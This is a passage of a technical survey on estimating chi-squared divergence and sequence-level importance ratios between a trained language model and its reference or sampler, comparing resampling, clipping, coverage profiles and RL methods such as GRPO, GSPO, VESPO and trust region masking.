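In the average of $L_T$ under $\pi$, each string contributes in proportion to $\pi^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the same weighting as in the product form of χ². Most of the average therefore comes from strings with about 59.9 percent heads, while the trained model typically writes strings with 55 percent.

In 1,000 symbols, the trained model produces 599 or more heads about once in 1,000 tries. In 10,000 symbols, the chance of 5,990 or more is about 3 in $10^{23}$. The reference model typically produces 50 percent heads and reaches 599 out of 1,000 about twice in ten billion tries, so its column in the table is much worse.

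It is hard to tell from an estimate that the sample missed these strings. For a typical sample of 100 strings of 1,000 symbols from the trained model, the average of $L_T$ is roughly 7,000, with an estimated standard error of about 4,000. The true value is 21,000, more than three standard errors higher. At 10,000 symbols, a million strings typically give an average around $10^{37}$, less than a millionth of the true value of $1.6 \times 10^{43}$. The estimator is still correct on average, but only because very rare batches give extremely large values.

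A log-normal approximation shows how general this is. Suppose $\log L_T$ is roughly normal with variance $s^2$. Since $L_T$ must average one under the reference model, the mean of $\log L_T$ is then $-s^2/2$ there and $+s^2/2$ under the trained model. Among the strings that carry χ², it is $3s^2/2$. The trained model therefore has to exceed its own typical value by $s^2$, which is $s$ standard deviations. The approximation also gives

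$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{s^2}{2}, \qquad 1 + \chi^2 \approx e^{s^2}, \qquad \frac{M_3}{M_2^2} \approx e^{s^2}, \qquad \frac{M_4}{M_2^2} \approx e^{4s^2}.$$

So the number of responses needed from the trained model is about 100 times χ². The value of $s$ is 3.2 for 1,000 coin symbols and 10 for 10,000.

Estimating $\log(1+\chi^2)$ from a few dozen responses, as the mean of $\log L_T$ plus half its variance, works for the coin model but fails for rare tokens. A small sample of log-ratios gives little information about the tail if no sampled value falls there. At the position where one token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the formula gives 0.50, but the true value is 4.6.

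### Effective sample size

Importance sampling uses responses from one model to stand for another. To estimate the trained model's average reward from the reference model's responses, we multiply each response's reward by its importance weight, here $L_T$, and average. χ² has a standard role in this method. If a few responses have nearly all the weight, the rest contribute almost nothing, and the effective sample size is the number of direct samples from the trained model that would be about as informative:

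$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{N}{1 + \chi^2}.$$

In importance sampling, a million strings of 1,000 coin symbols from the reference model are about as informative as 48 strings from the trained model. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews the theory that expresses the required sample size in terms of χ².

In practice, the effective sample size is estimated from the sampled weights. *A Tutorial on Particle Filtering and Smoothing* (Doucet and Johansen, 2008) gives the usual estimate, $1/\sum_i W_i^2$, where $W_i$ is each sample's share of the total weight. This estimate always lies between 1 and $N$, so solving for χ² gives at most $N - 1$, whatever the true value is. For 1,000 strings of 1,000 coin symbols, the true effective sample size is 0.05, but the estimate from a typical batch is about 10.

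A worse case comes from a rare response. Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in a million tries, the trained model writes it half the time, and all other responses keep their relative probabilities. Then $1 + \chi^2$ is about 250,000. But 10,000 responses from the reference model will probably not include that response, so every weight will be about one half and the estimated effective sample size will be 10,000, the maximum. Sampling from the trained model exposes the problem, since half of its responses have a ratio of 500,000. The blogger Xi'an, in *importance sampling with infinite variance*, gives a similar warning after a test with two exponential distributions, that further sampling may produce a much lower effective sample size.

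*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an alternative that uses KL instead of χ², dividing $N$ by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalized weights and equal weights. This alternative is less sensitive to one large weight, but it also lies between 1 and $N$, so the KL it implies cannot exceed $\log N$.

### How many samples reweighting needs

The variance is not always the right guide to cost. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the required number of samples is about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the KL is that of the target from the sampling distribution. Let $Y$ be a response from the trained model, and draw $N = e^{\mathrm{KL} + t}$ responses from the reference model. For any function $f$ of the response whose mean square under the trained model is at most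 one, the average absolute error of the reweighted estimate is at most

$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr\big(\log L_T(Y) > \mathrm{KL} + t/2\big)} .$$

The bound is small once $t$ is well above the usual fluctuations of $\log L_T$. With only $N = e^{\mathrm{KL}-t}$ samples, the method cannot reliably estimate even the constant function 1, because the average weight will probably be close to zero when it should be one.

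One of their examples has the same form as the coin model, with two binomial distributions. Judged by variance, the required sample size grows as $1.01^T$, or $e^{0.00995T}$. The theorem gives $e^{0.0050T}$, up to a factor for fluctuations of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the exponent. This growth is still exponential, but the exponent is half as large. The variance overstates the required sample size because extremely rare strings with extremely large weights dominate it, and an estimate can be close to the truth nearly all the time even when the sample contains none of these strings.

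*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap that the theorem leaves around $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. It considers a sequence of problems that grow harder as the number of samples $N$ grows, and shows that the estimated total weight approaches one if and only if $L_T(Y)/N$ approaches zero in probability. So $N$ must be large compared with the ratio for nearly every response that the trained model writes, not just the typical ratio.

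For 1,000 coin symbols, the fluctuations cancel the whole saving. $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 149, but allowing for values of $\log L_T$ up to two standard deviations above the mean raises the requirement to about 82,000, which exceeds the $1 + \chi^2$ of 21,000. The saving appears only in longer strings. At 10,000 symbols, the same allowance gives about $10^{30}$, compared with a χ² of $10^{43}$.

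The same reasoning applies to estimating χ² itself, because averaging $L_T$ over the trained model's responses is also importance sampling, with a target distribution proportional to $\pi^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL of that target from the trained model is 0.0049 nats per coin symbol, almost the same as the KL of the trained model from the reference. The $10^{44}$ in the table therefore overstates how many responses we need if we want an estimate that is *usually* within about 20 percent and accept an occasional enormous error. By that standard, we need about 70,000 responses at 1,000 symbols and about $10^{30}$ at 10,000. Nobody could generate $10^{30}$ responses, so the relaxed standard makes estimation feasible only at moderate lengths.

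Chatterjee and Diaconis also explain why the standard error computed from the samples cannot be used to detect a bad estimate. They prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will very probably fall below it at or before some sample size that is the same for every pair of distributions. The sample size given by the proof is too large to use in practice (about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the theorem only establishes the point in principle. In a more practical numerical example, they drew up to a million samples, each consisting of 100 tosses of a fair coin, with a coin that has a heads probability of 0.7 as the target. χ² for this pair is 2.8 million, but the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and misrepresented the actual error.

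Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and trusting the estimate only when this average is small, for example below 0.01. In the batch of 100 coin strings described earlier, one string has about half of the total weight, so the check would detect that failure. It would miss the rare response in the effective-sample-size example, which is essentially their own counterexample.

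### When the variance need not grow exponentially

A version of this problem in reinforcement learning is off-policy evaluation, which uses data generated by one policy to estimate how much reward another would earn. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, compare three sets of weights. The crude estimator multiplies the total reward by the ratio for the whole trajectory, $L_T$. The per-decision estimator multiplies the reward at step $t$ by only $L_t$, because later actions cannot affect that reward. The stationary estimator uses the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of being in a given state and taking a given action at step $t$, regardless of the path that led there.

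They prove that the crude estimator's variance grows at least exponentially with length if the policies keep differing and the process mixes well. They also prove that $L_T$ goes to zero with probability one under the policy that generated the data, even though its average stays at one. Ten thousand coin symbols from the reference model typically have a ratio of about $e^{-50}$.

The variance of the per-decision estimator grows no faster than $T^2$ if the discount factor times the largest possible token ratio is at most one. In the coin model the largest ratio is 1.1, so the discount factor must be 0.909 or less. A reward 100 symbols into the string would then count for less than a ten-thousandth of its value. The same limit on growth holds if the expected reward declines fast enough. With little discounting and steady rewards, the variance again grows exponentially.

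The stationary estimator needs much less data. Its variance grows at most as $T^2$ if the ratios for states and for single actions are bounded and a continuity condition holds. Suppose we want the expected number of heads in 1,000 symbols under the trained model, and we have one string from the reference model. The stationary estimator counts the heads and multiplies by 1.1, which gives 550 on average with a standard deviation of 17. The crude estimator multiplies the count by $L_T$, and its relative variance is about 25,000.

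This works because the reward for a symbol doesn't depend on how the string began. For text, where only one path leads to each state, the stationary ratio is just $L_t$. The method helps only if a short summary of the prefix contains everything that matters for the reward. It cannot help with χ² over whole responses, because there the ratio is the quantity we want, not a weight. If we replace the ratio with its average given a summary of the response, we get the χ² between the two distributions of summaries, which is a lower bound but may be far below the true value.

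Even for rewards, dropping factors from the product does not always reduce variance over short horizons. Liu and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the variance is 0.23 for the crude estimator, 0.27 for the per-decision estimator and 0.32 for the stationary estimator. Conditioning makes each term less noisy, but it can also make the terms for different steps more positively correlated.

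### Clipping, trimming and learned ratios

The simplest way to control the noise is to clip the ratios, replacing every ratio above a cap with the cap. For 1,000 coin symbols and a cap of 1,000, fewer than 200 responses are enough to estimate the clipped average to within 10 percent. But the clipped average is about 390, while the true average is about 21,000. At 10,000 symbols nearly every ratio exceeds the cap, so the estimate is close to 1,000.

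Trimming, which discards the largest ratios in the sample, has the same bias. If we drop the top 1 percent, the average at 1,000 symbols settles near 4,500, however many responses we draw. At 10,000 symbols the trimmed average is too low by a factor of about $10^{14}$. Laidlaw and colleagues use both clipping and trimming. A clipped or trimmed average can still be a useful training signal, but it measures a quantity much smaller than chi-squared.

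Another family of methods learns the density ratio from samples. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) fit the ratio between the distributions of dispreferred and preferred responses by minimizing a Bregman divergence, a measure of error built from a convex function. With one choice of that function, the method amounts to training a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of response. They have to learn the ratio because nobody can compute the probability of a given text under the distribution of responses people prefer.

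We can compute a response's probability under both the trained model and its reference, so $L_T$ is exact for any response we have. But responses where $L_T$ is large are hard to find, and a classifier trained on the same samples has no examples of them either.

Learned ratios also inherit the instability. According to Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, the ratio in Higuchi and Suzuki's method can diverge when the two distributions favor different responses, and training without a stabilizing transformation suffers from exploding gradients. They put a mixture of the two distributions in the denominator. Applied to our two models, that would be

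$$\frac{\pi}{\alpha \pi + (1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{L_T}{\alpha L_T + 1 - \alpha} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The bound makes estimation easy, but it also removes the multiplicative growth with output length that distinguishes χ². With $\alpha = 0.1$, the χ² of the trained model from the mixture cannot exceed 9. The coin model practically reaches that limit at 10,000 symbols, so an output a hundred times longer would not noticeably increase χ². This matters little for Takahashi and colleagues, who want a stable way to obtain the preferred distribution and can recover it from the bounded ratio.

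### Resampling along the way

Sequential Monte Carlo instead corrects the sample as each response grows. It generates $N$ responses in parallel. At each step, it draws a next token for every response from the trained model and records the token ratio $\rho_t$ as a weight. It then resamples by drawing $N$ of the extended prefixes with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Prefixes with large ratios tend to be duplicated, and the others tend to disappear.

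After each resampling step, the population approximates the distribution $q_t$ from the product form of χ². The average of $\rho_t$ at each step therefore estimates one factor of that product, and multiplying the averages estimates $1 + \chi^2$. In the coin model, resampling gives a relative variance of about $0.0097\,T/N$, which grows linearly with length. A 10 percent standard error at 1,000 symbols takes 970 strings, compared with 1.6 million without resampling. At 10,000 symbols, it takes 9,700 strings, compared with $10^{44}$.

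Doucet and Johansen illustrate this gain with a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. The samples come from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, and the task is to estimate the normalizing constant. For plain importance sampling in $n$ dimensions, the relative variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\left(\frac{\sigma^4}{2\sigma^2 - 1}\right)^{n/2} - 1\right],$$

and with resampling it is about $\frac{n}{N}\big[(\sigma^4/(2\sigma^2-1))^{1/2} - 1\big]$. For $\sigma^2 = 1.2$ they report that a relative variance of 0.01 takes about $2 \times 10^{23}$ samples without resampling and about $10^4$ with it, an improvement of 19 orders of magnitude.

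The formulas are right, but these figures are for $\sigma = 1.2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1.2$, the base of the power is $1.44/1.4 = 1.0286$, not 1.103. Its 500th power is 1.3 million, so plain importance sampling needs about 130 million samples and resampling needs about 1,400. The improvement of five orders of magnitude still supports the argument.

Both this example and the coin model have independent components, which suits the method unusually well. In general, linear growth depends on what Doucet and Johansen call forgetting, meaning that the distant past soon stops affecting what comes next. Text often lacks this property. If an early choice of language or approach determines how much the two models differ a thousand tokens later, resampling may eliminate the important prefixes before their weights reflect their importance.

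Repeated resampling also reduces the variety of early tokens. After enough steps, all surviving responses descend from a single early prefix, so they represent recent tokens well but openings badly. Implementations therefore often resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, typically $N/2$. Never resampling is worse. When Doucet and Johansen tested a model of financial volatility with 1,000 samples and no resampling, only a few tens of samples had significant weight after ten steps, and a single one dominated after fifty.

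Language models allow a further improvement, because both next-token distributions are available at every prefix. Doucet and Johansen show that the noise added at each step is smallest when the sampling distribution matches the target's own next-step distribution. For χ², this means drawing each token with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + c_t}\,\frac{\pi(a \mid h_t)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h_t)}$$

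and giving the response a weight of $1 + c_t$ at that step. The product of these weights along a response averages exactly $1 + \chi^2$, even without resampling. In the pair of coins where the second depends on the first, the product is $1.01^2$ after a first heads and 1.01 after a first tails. The new sampling distribution gives heads first with probability 0.599, and the average is 1.0161, as before. When the token-level χ² is the same after every prefix, as in the coin model, a single string gives the exact answer.

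This method requires generating new responses, with both models running at every step, because the responses from training come from the wrong distribution. The remaining noise comes from variation in the product between responses, which can be large. In the earlier example, both models write a certain first token 1 percent of the time and diverge, by 20 nats, only after that token. The token also appears 1 percent of the time under the new distribution, so a batch of 50 responses will probably miss it, and a 10 percent standard error takes about 9,900 responses.

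### Tail probabilities of the ratio

Another option is to stop estimating the mean of $L_T$ and report how often it is large. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile for this purpose. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_M = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\big(L_T \ge M\big),$$

the share of the trained model's responses that it was at least $M$ times as likely to write as the reference model was. In their own work the first distribution is the training data and the second is a pretrained model. The data's probabilities are unknown there, so they cannot compute the profile directly except when the data come from a teacher model. A trained model and its reference pose no such difficulty.

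The share of responses with a ratio above a given threshold is easy to estimate and has reliable error bars. For 1,000 coin symbols, 27 percent of responses have a ratio of at least 1,000, and about 270 samples are enough to estimate this share with a relative standard error of 10 percent. About 0.3 percent have a ratio of at least a million. If none of 3,000 sampled responses exceeds a threshold, we can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 responses do.

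Chen and colleagues prove that when best-of-$M$ sampling from a model is used to match a better policy, its success rate falls short by roughly the profile's value at $M$, the share of that policy's responses with ratios above $M$. Beh and colleagues' condition for reweighting amounts to requiring that $\mathrm{Cov}_{\varepsilon N}$ go to zero for every fixed fraction $\varepsilon$.

Both divergences give upper bounds on the profile. Chen and colleagues show that $\mathrm{Cov}_M \le \mathrm{KL}/\log(M/e)$ for $M \ge e$, and Markov's inequality gives $\mathrm{Cov}_M \le (1+\chi^2)/M$. For 1,000 coin symbols and $M$ equal to a million, the KL bound is 39 percent and the χ² bound is 2 percent. The χ² bound is tighter far out in the tail, but measuring the profile directly gives 0.3 percent, which is more accurate than either bound and doesn't require estimating χ².

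Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task with sequences of several lengths and measured the divergence from the data. At the end of training, KL grew linearly with sequence length, while coverage did not vary with length. Coverage also predicted success in best-of-$M$ sampling better than KL did when $M$ was large. Coverage can vary with length in other models, such as the coin model, where the share of ratios above 1,000 rises from 27 percent at 1,000 symbols to nearly 100 percent at 10,000.

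The profile contains the same information as χ² if we know it at every threshold, because

$$1 + \chi^2 = \int_0^\infty \Pr_{y \sim \pi}(L_T \ge u)\, du .$$

A sample of $N$ responses determines the integrand only down to probabilities of about $1/N$. A response that the trained model writes with probability $10^{-4}$, with a ratio of $10^{12}$, adds $10^8$ to χ² but would probably be absent from a sample of 1,000. The reported profile would still be accurate to within its error bars at every threshold, but the estimate of χ² from the same sample could be wrong by any factor.

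## Density ratios of whole responses in language-model reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on language models needs density ratios of whole responses even without a χ² penalty, because the model that writes the training responses is rarely identical to the model that learns from them. Call the first model the sampler, $\mu$, and the second the learner, $\pi$. The learner should maximize the average reward of its own responses, but it has only the sampler's responses to learn from. Importance weights correct for the difference:

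$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\, W A \,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \big], \qquad W = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t .$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, the response's reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for the same prompt. The ratio $w_t$ is the learner's probability of token $t$ divided by the sampler's. $W$ is a sequence ratio with the sampler in place of the reference model, so its variance over the sampler's responses is the χ² divergence of the learner from the sampler. If the other factors in the gradient are unrelated to $W$, the effective size of a batch is its actual size divided by $1 + \chi^2$.

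### Stale samplers and mismatched engines

The sampler falls behind the learner because generating text is slow. Training code usually splits each large batch of responses into mini-batches and updates the learner after each one, so the last mini-batch comes from a model several updates older than the learner. In asynchronous systems, the sampler keeps generating text while the learner trains, so a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

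The other cause is software. Inference engines such as vLLM, which generate text quickly, use different numerical routines from the engines that compute gradients, so the same parameters give slightly different probabilities. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, separate the two causes by factoring the token ratio:

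$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid h_t)} \times \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ has the sampler's parameters but runs in the training engine. The first factor is the engine mismatch and the second is the staleness.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, suffer most from the mismatch, because a rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token. In *Trust Region Masking*, Li and colleagues describe a case where the sampler gives a token probability 0.9 and the learner gives it 0.001. They report a ratio of about 900, which is the sampler's probability divided by the learner's. The gradient uses the inverse, about 0.0011. The position still adds a lot of variance, because the learner gives all the other tokens a combined probability of 0.999 while the sampler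 gives them only 0.1, which makes $1 + c_t$ at least about 10.

Two 2025 reports, *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* and *When Speed Kills Stability*, drew attention to the problem. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of them, a sharp rise in the engine mismatch often accompanies a collapse in training. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that *When Speed Kills Stability* found larger numerical differences on Nvidia's Ampere chips than on its newer Hopper chips, large enough to make training collapse even with an up-to-date sampler.

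### Drift from the sampler and drift from the reference

The learner is usually much closer to its sampler than to the reference model. Suppose training raises the probability of heads in the coin model from 0.50 to 0.55 in 100 equal updates, and the sampler is ten updates behind. At the end of training, the sampler's probability of heads is 0.545. The token-level χ² is 0.0001 between learner and sampler and 0.01 between learner and reference, because χ² grows with the square of a small difference.

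Over 1,000 symbols, the χ² of the learner is 0.11 from this stale sampler and 21,000 from the reference. The χ² from the stale sampler rises to 1.7 at 10,000 symbols and 24,000 at 100,000. With a tenth of the drift, the response must therefore be about a hundred times as long to reach the same χ².

Penalizing drift from the reference does little to control drift from the sampler. Huang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward in a run where the sampler lagged by up to 12 updates, testing only one small weight, $\beta = 0.001$. Training still collapsed, and its peak accuracy was lower than without the penalty.

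The gap can be much larger than in either case when the training text comes from a different model. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reweights supervised fine-tuning data by the ratio of the probabilities assigned by the trained model and the model that wrote the data. One version weights every token by the ratio for the whole response. Another weights each token by the ratio for the text after it, on the view that a token is a poor training example if the trained model would never continue it that way. On logic puzzles, the paper's best method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base after reinforcement learning from 13.1 to 38.3 percent.

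They also introduce a version that shares one weight across each block of tokens, to shorten the effective product. But that weight is still a product of the ratios of all the tokens after the block, so early blocks have nearly as long a product as before. Discounting and clipping, which they apply to both the token ratios and the final weights, limit the variance more.

### Single-token ratios

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone:

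$$g_{\text{token}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[ A \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

The variance of each weight is now only a token-level χ². Zheng and colleagues explain when this is a reasonable substitute. Write each token ratio as $w_t = 1 + \delta_t$. Then

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) = 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t + \text{products of two or more } \delta\text{'s}.$$

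Dropping the products from the sequence objective gives an objective whose gradient is $g_{\text{token}}$. The approximation holds when the sampler is recent and the engines compute nearly the same probabilities.

The approximation is less accurate for the gradient than for the objective. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VESPO* that the exact weight on every token is $W$, so a single-token ratio leaves out the first-order term $\delta_s$ of every other token. In a 10,000-token response, each ratio leaves out 9,999 of these terms. With the stale coin sampler, every token ratio is within about 1 percent of 1, but $W$ has a standard deviation of 0.33 over 1,000 symbols. The approximation needs both short responses and a small drift, and according to Shen and colleagues, training on reasoning problems often has neither.

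Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* that for any single response, the gap between the two gradients is at most proportional to $e^D - 1$, where $D = \sum_t |\log w_t|$. The bound is very loose because the absolute values keep positive and negative values of $\log w_t$ from canceling. For 1,000 symbols from the stale coin sampler, $D$ is about 10 and $e^D - 1$ is about 22,000, although $W$ is usually within about a third of 1.

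Their method, selective importance sampling, reduces $D$ by setting some token ratios to one. It accepts each token with probability $w_t/M_t$, where $M_t$ is the largest ratio in the vocabulary at that position, and treats accepted tokens as if the learner had generated them. But accepted tokens still need a correction. If the sampler is a fair coin and the learner gives heads probability 0.55, the test always accepts heads. A string of $T$ heads then has $D = 0$, but its true ratio is $1.1^T$. The paper reports consistent gains in accuracy across several algorithms, so the method may help for some other reason, such as less noise.

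The Qwen experiments provide the best evidence that single-token ratios can be enough. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They deliberately enlarged the engine mismatch by generating text in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit. Training was stable with an up-to-date sampler and token ratios capped at 5, but it quickly collapsed without the ratios.

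Staleness made the same setup fragile. Splitting each batch into two or four mini-batches made training collapse early unless it used both clipping and routing replay, which makes the learner reuse the subnetworks chosen when the text was generated or first rescored. With four or eight mini-batches, training stayed stable only when the learner replayed the *inference* engine's choices. Routing replay reduces the drift instead of correcting for it by reweighting, but it introduces bias because the model trained with forced routing differs slightly from the one used later. It gave no improvement when the sampler was up to date.

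### The geometric mean in GSPO

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), an earlier method from the Qwen team, gives the whole response one weight but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$W^{1/T} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log w_t\Big).$$

It then clips this weight as PPO does. The variance almost disappears. For 1,000 symbols from the stale coin sampler, the standard deviation falls from 0.33 to 0.0003.

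However, the weight then varies so little that it hardly corrects anything. Shen and colleagues also show that the weight depends on length in the wrong way. Two responses of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, each with an average log-ratio of 0.001 per token, both get a weight of 1.001, although their true ratios are 2.7 and 22,000. As responses get longer, the target distribution implied by the weights moves back toward the sampler.

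GSPO's clipping limits have the same problem, since they are strict for short responses and very permissive for long ones. Shen and colleagues used the official limits, 0.0003 below one and 0.0004 above. The upper limit corresponds to a sequence ratio of 1.2 in a 500-token response and about 700 in a 16,384-token response.

Shen and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding length normalization to their own method. Dividing $\log W$ by $T$ made training collapse around step 350. Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ caused periodic spikes in the gradient, while training without normalization was stable. They attribute the collapse to long responses dominating each batch and pushing the model toward even longer ones. GSPO also collapsed in one run, around step 1,200, after responses grew past 3,000 tokens. Staleness alone does not explain that collapse, because the run split each batch into only four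 mini-batches, the least stale setting they tried.

### Truncated sequence ratios

Truncated importance sampling clips the sequence ratio at a cap:

$$W_{\text{trunc}} = \min(W, c).$$

Capping the ratio at $c$ prevents any response from counting more than $c$ times, but the learner gets too little signal from responses it favors much more than the sampler does. With the stale coin sampler and a cap of 8, the weight lost at 1,000 symbols is negligible. If the sampler were the original fair coin, the same cap would keep only 28 percent of the total weight.

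Huang and colleagues compared caps of 2 and 8 on token ratios, geometric means and whole-sequence ratios. They trained Qwen2-1.5B on grade-school mathematics problems, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens and a sampler up to 12 updates behind. Truncating the sequence ratio at 8 delayed training collapse the longest but did not prevent it. Training with this method also collapsed with Qwen2.5-7B at a lag of ten updates, and at a lag of two when responses could reach 12,288 tokens and include calls to outside tools.

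### Smooth weights in VESPO

VESPO, short for variational sequence-level soft policy optimization, replaces $W$ with a weight that peaks near one and falls off on both sides:

$$\phi(W) = W^{c_1} e^{c_2(1 - W)} .$$

Shen and colleagues derive this shape by looking for a distribution $Q$ that is close to the sampler but shifted toward the learner, and that keeps the average of $W$ under $Q$ below a limit. If $Q$ were the learner, that average would be $1 + \chi^2$, so the limit bounds a quantity closely related to $\chi^2$.

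In practice they choose $c_1$ and $c_2$ by trial: 2 and 3 for responses with a positive advantage, 3 and 2 for a negative one. The resulting weights compare with the other methods as follows, for a 1,000-token response:

| True ratio $W$ | Truncated at 8 | GSPO before clipping | VESPO, positive advantage | VESPO, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
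| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.001 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.002 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.00002 |

VESPO gives almost no weight to responses whose ratio is far above one, although the exact gradient weights these most. Its weights never exceed 1.25, so their variance stays small at any length. But the weights can also be so small that very little signal remains. With the original fair coin as the sampler, a typical string of 1,000 symbols would get a weight of 0.0009 if its advantage were positive and 0.000002 if it were negative.

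Shen and colleagues compared VESPO with GRPO, GSPO and SAPO, a method that smoothly reduces the weight of tokens with extreme ratios. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, for 1,500 steps with a maximum sequence length of 16,384 tokens. These are average accuracies on four sets of mathematics problems, in percent:

| Mini-batches per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
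| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 20.9 | 64.5 |
| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 16.5 | 61.8 |

VESPO loses 8 points between the least and most stale settings, but it leads at every setting. Its advantage is much smaller on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. With eight mini-batches, it tied with SAPO at 60.9 percent on Qwen3-8B-Base and beat GRPO by 1.5 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The large gain may therefore come largely from the routing problem in mixture-of-experts models. For every method, the paper reports the checkpoint with the best average on the test problems, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic and can hide a later collapse.

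The reward during VESPO's training followed nearly the same curve at every level of staleness. This suggests that the ratios stayed moderate, because if they had often been far from one, most responses would have had almost no weight. However, an optimizer that rescales small gradients could partly hide such a loss of weight.

### Masking whole responses

Masking removes an entire response if the sampler and learner differ too much on it. Li and colleagues motivate this in *Trust Region Masking* by bounding the difference between the improvement the single-token objective predicts and the true improvement, for rewards between 0 and 1.

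At each position, the error has two factors. One measures how much the learner's changed choice of token affects the expected reward, and the other measures how much the distribution of prefixes has shifted. Let $\delta$ be the largest token-level KL after any prefix and $K$ the KL over the whole response, both of the sampler from the learner. The bounds differ in how they limit the shift in prefixes:

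| Bound on the error | Limit on the shift in prefixes | Value for $T = 4{,}096$, $\delta = 0.0001$, $K = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| $T(T-1)\,\delta$ | Differences in probability add up token by token | 1,677 |
| $\tfrac{4}{3}\, T^{3/2} \delta$ | KL adds up, and the shift grows with its square root | 35 |
| $2T\sqrt{\delta K}$ | The KL of the whole response limits every prefix at once | 8.2 |

The last bound grows in proportion to $T$ only if $K$ stays fixed as responses get longer. The example assumes that the average token-level KL is about one fortieth of the maximum. If the token-level KL were at its maximum at every position, $K$ would be 0.41 and the bound would be 52, which is worse than the bound in the middle row.

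A version of the last bound that measures differences in probability directly gives 4.1. The true improvement can never exceed 1, although Li and colleagues call this bound non-vacuous. It guarantees an improvement only if the single-token objective gives an estimate above 4.1, which would be at least 3.1 too high. The $T^{3/2}$ bound falls below 1 at this length only if $\delta$ is under 0.000003.

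The masking rule computes the exact token-level KL at every position of a sampled response and drops the response if the largest value exceeds a threshold. The proof requires the KL to stay within the threshold after every prefix the sampler could reach, in which case the mask never removes anything, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If any reachable prefix exceeds the threshold, the bound does not apply, and even a few discarded responses may have mattered a great deal because they tend to have large ratios. In practice, masking mainly protects the gradient from extreme responses and helps detect drift, since many rejections are a sign of it.

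Discarding a response when any of its tokens exceeds the threshold also removes a larger share of long responses. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, about 90 percent of 1,000-token responses are kept but only 37 percent of 10,000-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length.

They tested masking on Qwen3-8B-Base with different engines for generation and training. Training was stable with a threshold of either 0.05 on the largest token-level KL or 0.001 on the average. Doubling either threshold alone made training fail, but training was stable when both doubled thresholds were applied together. A threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the $\delta$ in the table. At 4,096 tokens it would put the $T^{3/2}$ bound, after applying the limits on each factor, at about 2,600, so the guarantee does not explain why these runs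 succeeded.

Huang and colleagues had less success masking responses by the sequence ratio itself. At thresholds of 2 and 8, the mask could remove nearly every response and leave nothing to learn from. This is odd because the true ratio averages one under the sampler, so at most one response in eight can have a ratio above 8. Either a lower limit removed most of the responses, or the recorded sampler probabilities were not the ones that produced the text.

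### Smaller steps when few responses count

Huang and colleagues leave the truncated weights as they are and change the size of the update. They compute the effective sample size of each batch from the untruncated sequence ratios and divide it by the number of responses. This fraction estimates $1/(1 + \chi^2)$. The learning rate $\eta$ then becomes

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta \sqrt{\frac{\text{fraction in this batch}}{\text{fraction with an up-to-date sampler}}} .$$

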